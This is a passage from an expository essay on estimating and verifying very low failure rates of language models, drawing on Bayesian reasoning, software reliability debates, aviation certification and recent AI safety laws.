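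P(no proof | unsafe) / P(no proof | safe)

The likelihood ratio for the absence of a proof is the probability that there would be no proof if the system were unsafe, divided by the probability that there would be none if it were safe. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds.

A sound verifier never proves an unsafe system safe, so the probability of getting no proof is 1 if the system is unsafe. For a large language model, that probability is also 1 if the model is safe, because no existing method could prove that it is safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and someone who thought the model had a 10% chance of being unsafe should still think so.

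The answer is different for a small neural network of a kind that verifiers handle routinely. If a verifier finds a proof for 95% of the safe ones, then 5% of safe networks lack a proof, compared with all unsafe ones, and the ratio is 20. A 10% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 9, then rises to odds of 20 to 9, or a 69% chance.

That calculation assumes that someone ran the verifier. If half of all developers never run it, a safe network lacks a proof 52.5% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.9, and the chance that the network is unsafe rises only to 17%. A customer should therefore ask whether anyone tried to prove the network safe. The same question applies to the ordinary software around a language model, such as the code that controls which files an agent may open. If experts have tried and failed to prove that this code works, it may well have a flaw.

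Developers' choice to build systems that nobody can verify doesn't make a particular model more likely to fail. But one could object that they should not benefit from that choice, which may justify asking them for more evidence, or for a simpler design where one would do. A ratio of 1 is not reassuring, though, because it leaves any earlier reasons for worry as strong as they were.

### When the assumptions may be wrong

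Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the failure and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is just over 1 in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure.

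For the language model, suppose there is a 1% chance that the assumptions behind the estimate of 1 in 100 million are wrong, and that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 if they are. The overall rate is

0.99 × 1/100,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1.01 in a million

At a billion messages a day, that is about 1,000 failures instead of 10. About 99% of the total comes from the second term, so a more precise estimate would hardly change it.

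A proof wouldn't change the total much either if its assumptions were equally doubtful. It would reduce the first term to zero, lowering the total from 1.01 to 1.00 in a million. The same arithmetic limits the value of a certificate that depends on a doubtful model of the world.

For language models, 1% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the assumptions are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They also cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found about 11% of the statistical results were flawed. At one set of sample sizes, 14% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten, even though the test and deployment prompts came from the same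 source.

Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. It did contain a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. The analysis used the survival of the Earth and stars as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The corrected argument put the maximum risk even lower, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the system is dangerous.

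Doubt about a tiny estimate should, on balance, raise it, because the true rate can be much further above the estimate than below it. If the estimate is 1 in 100 million, the true rate can be lower by at most 1 in 100 million, but it could be higher by thousands of times that amount.

Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments reduce the doubt, and that a small remaining doubt is acceptable when the stakes are low enough. The figures of 1% and 1 in 10,000 are guesses, but they determine the formula's answer, so a developer should spend effort on testing them.

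### What a proof would still add

A proof is much more valuable if its assumptions can hold when the estimate's assumptions fail. If the proof and the estimate each have an independent 1% chance of resting on wrong assumptions, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases, and the overall failure rate falls from 1 in a million to about 1 in 100 million. Most of this gain comes from independence, since a second estimate with independent assumptions would lower the rate to 2 in 100 million. The gain disappears if the proof and the estimate share a mistake, such as a specification that leaves out one kind of harm.

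Proofs also help more when failures are common. Suppose the estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the assumptions are wrong and the rate is actually 1 in 1,000. The overall rate is then 1.09 in 10,000. A proof with the same chance of wrong assumptions, and the same failure rate if they are wrong, would cut it to 1 in 100,000. A proof about every possible input also still holds when an attacker chooses the input.

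Even a partial proof can save a lot of testing, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains. Suppose the target is a failure rate of 1 in a billion, and a proof rules out failures everywhere except in a region that contains 0.1% of the inputs. The failure rate within that region then only has to be below 1 in a million. Showing this takes three million failure-free runs on inputs drawn from the region, instead of three billion on inputs drawn from all of them. If the region contains less than a billionth of the inputs, no tests are necessary. But this works only if the tester knows how probable the region is.

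### The debate over ultra-high reliability

Software engineers argued about the same problem in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over control of aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that should have only a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

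Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is only 9%. To believe in a very low failure rate after a short test, the observer must have had good reason to believe in it before the test.

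They looked for such reasons and found each too weak. A good record is only limited evidence, because if a development method has succeeded in all ten previous uses, the same kind of reasoning gives only a 92% chance that it will succeed again. A proof may not match the real product, and if it contains an error, the true failure rate could be anything.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they would need only 16 days of testing to reach the same target. Developers of language models have some of this advantage because they can run many tests in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts were now whether the test environment was realistic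 and whether the program that judged the results was reliable, and both doubts also apply to tests of language models.

Some engineers wanted to abandon failure probabilities for software because they thought the numbers encouraged self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini replied that disagreements over which safety practices work best are about probabilities, because they concern which practices make accidents rarer. They also argued that how much engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence, so there is no single fixed limit.

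In a later approach, *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then fills in the rest of the prior in the way least favourable to the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this to self-driving cars. The aim is to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers. The standard method requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

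The difference comes from the starting odds. In the worst case, all the remaining probability is on the car being only just worse than human drivers. The first assessor starts at odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and needs 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by 2.1. The second starts at 1 to 9 and needs them multiplied by 171.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that under this approach, for some sets of beliefs, no number of later successes can restore the required confidence after a single failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when test results may be correlated, more clean runs can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence. Prompts that a developer generates from one template, or by rewording one request,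 could easily give correlated results.

The same worst-case reasoning shows how to reduce the doubt about the estimate of 1 in 100 million. Keep the 1% chance that its assumptions are wrong, but suppose that nobody knows the failure rate r in that case. Since r could be as high as 1, the overall rate could be as high as 1%. Now suppose that people review 50,000 randomly chosen answers from real use and find no failure. A high r would almost certainly have produced one, and a very low r does little harm. The contribution from wrong assumptions is now about

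0.01 × r × (1 − r)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰

This is largest, at 7 in 100 million, when r is about 1 in 50,000. Adding the original estimate gives a worst case of about 8 in 100 million. So a review far too small to measure a rate of 1 in 100 million can still rule out most of the ways the estimate could be badly wrong. This holds only for ordinary use, because 50,000 random answers will contain few skilled attacks.

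### How aviation supports 1 in a billion

The best-known target in this field is that a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces the target to the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million flight hours. About a tenth of these involved aircraft systems, or four per 10 million hours. The goal was to reduce that to less than one per 10 million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, if a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

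The acceptable failure rate depends on severity. The FAA allows a "hazardous" failure condition, which might kill a few people, about once in 10 million flight hours, and a "major" one about once in 100,000. It also warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

Engineers reach such low figures for hardware by combining parts they can test. If two independent components each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This doesn't work for two copies of the same software, because they share faults. Engineers therefore tried having separate teams write different versions of a program. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

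Developers of language models could make the same mistake with layers of defence. If a model and its output filter each fail once in 10,000 times, multiplying the rates gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 100 million. But if the filter misses 1% of the model's failures, the combined rate is 1 in a million.

Aviation authorities therefore don't ask for a measured failure rate for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an aviation software standard that gives no guidance on some methods of predicting reliability, because those methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Developers must instead follow a strict process, with 71 objectives for the most critical software. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this arrangement in 1993, because the authorities demand a very low failure probability and then accept evidence that can't establish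 one.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of why it may work anyway. A strict process gives assessors confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If p is the probability that it has none, and faulty software fails on each flight with probability q, the chance of n flights without a failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

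This probability never falls below p, however many flights there are. Suppose p is 90%, and the aircraft has made 1,000 flights without a software failure. Even with the least favourable q, the next 1,000 flights have a 97% chance of being failure-free, and the next 10,000 have a 93% chance. For the observer who knew nothing beforehand, those chances were 50% and 9%.

Early flights therefore only have to justify the next few months of service with a small fleet, and those months justify a longer period with a larger fleet. The weak point is p, which nobody has measured well. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers for their estimates and counting how many approved systems have never failed.

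This argument doesn't apply directly to chatbots. A model that samples its answers in the usual way assigns every harmful text some probability, so p is zero. A developer could replace "no faults" with "a failure rate below some tiny level", but would need evidence for that belief. Developers also release new models every few months, which weakens the case for relying on the previous model's record. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events it covers, but a chatbot's developer has to expect attackers every day.

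Gradual release is still worth copying. A developer who first gives a model to a small share of users can check the estimate against actual failures before releasing the model to everyone.

### What a tail estimate has to state

To use a tail estimate in a deployment decision, a developer has to convert it into expected harm and judge how wrong the estimate could be. That requires six pieces of information.

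- **Specification.** The estimate must define which outputs count as failures, and separate rude answers from weapon recipes.
- **Reference distribution.** It must describe where the prompts came from and how the model sampled its answers. Without this, nobody can multiply the rate by the number of messages. Attackers need an estimate of their own.
- **Judge error.** If the judge wrongly flags more answers than the model gets wrong, the estimate mostly measures the judge.
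- **Search for missed failure modes.** Importance sampling and splitting can miss a kind of failure without any sign in the data, so the developer should report what other methods looked for and found.
- **Check against real outcomes.** Earlier estimates made with the same method, compared with what later happened, show how often its assumptions fail.
- **Severity.** A rate that is acceptable for a minor harm may be far too high for a catastrophe.

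Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 answers a certain request harmfully 5 times in a trillion, one of the lowest published figures for a language model.

| Requirement | What is known about the Phi-4 estimate |
|---|---|
| Specification | An answer counts as harmful if a small language model scores it at 0.75 or more |
| Reference distribution | Phi-4's random answers to one fixed wording, with no distribution of prompts |
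| Judge error | Acknowledged, but not measured to anywhere near this precision |
| Missed failure modes | A search through 25 rewordings found one with a rate of 1.5 in 1,000; harmful answers that the altered model seldom gives could still be missing |
| Check against real outcomes | None; the method agreed with direct sampling only for rates down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Severity | The score rates the answer, not the harm that it would do |

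This number is a poor estimate of deployment risk, and Angell and colleagues did not present it as one. If one message in a million used the most dangerous rewording, that rewording alone would cause 1.5 harmful answers per billion messages, 300 times the rate for the original wording. The number is more useful for comparing wordings.

OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations meet more of these requirements, but they don't reach such rare failures.

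### What the law requires

Among current rules, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to asking for a tail estimate. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each major risk, though they may express the result in words instead of numbers.

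California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk partly by severity, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but sets no maximum probability. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

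None of these rules appears to require a numerical failure probability or a proof. The incident reports could still help check tail estimates, but only if developers state them before release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4.
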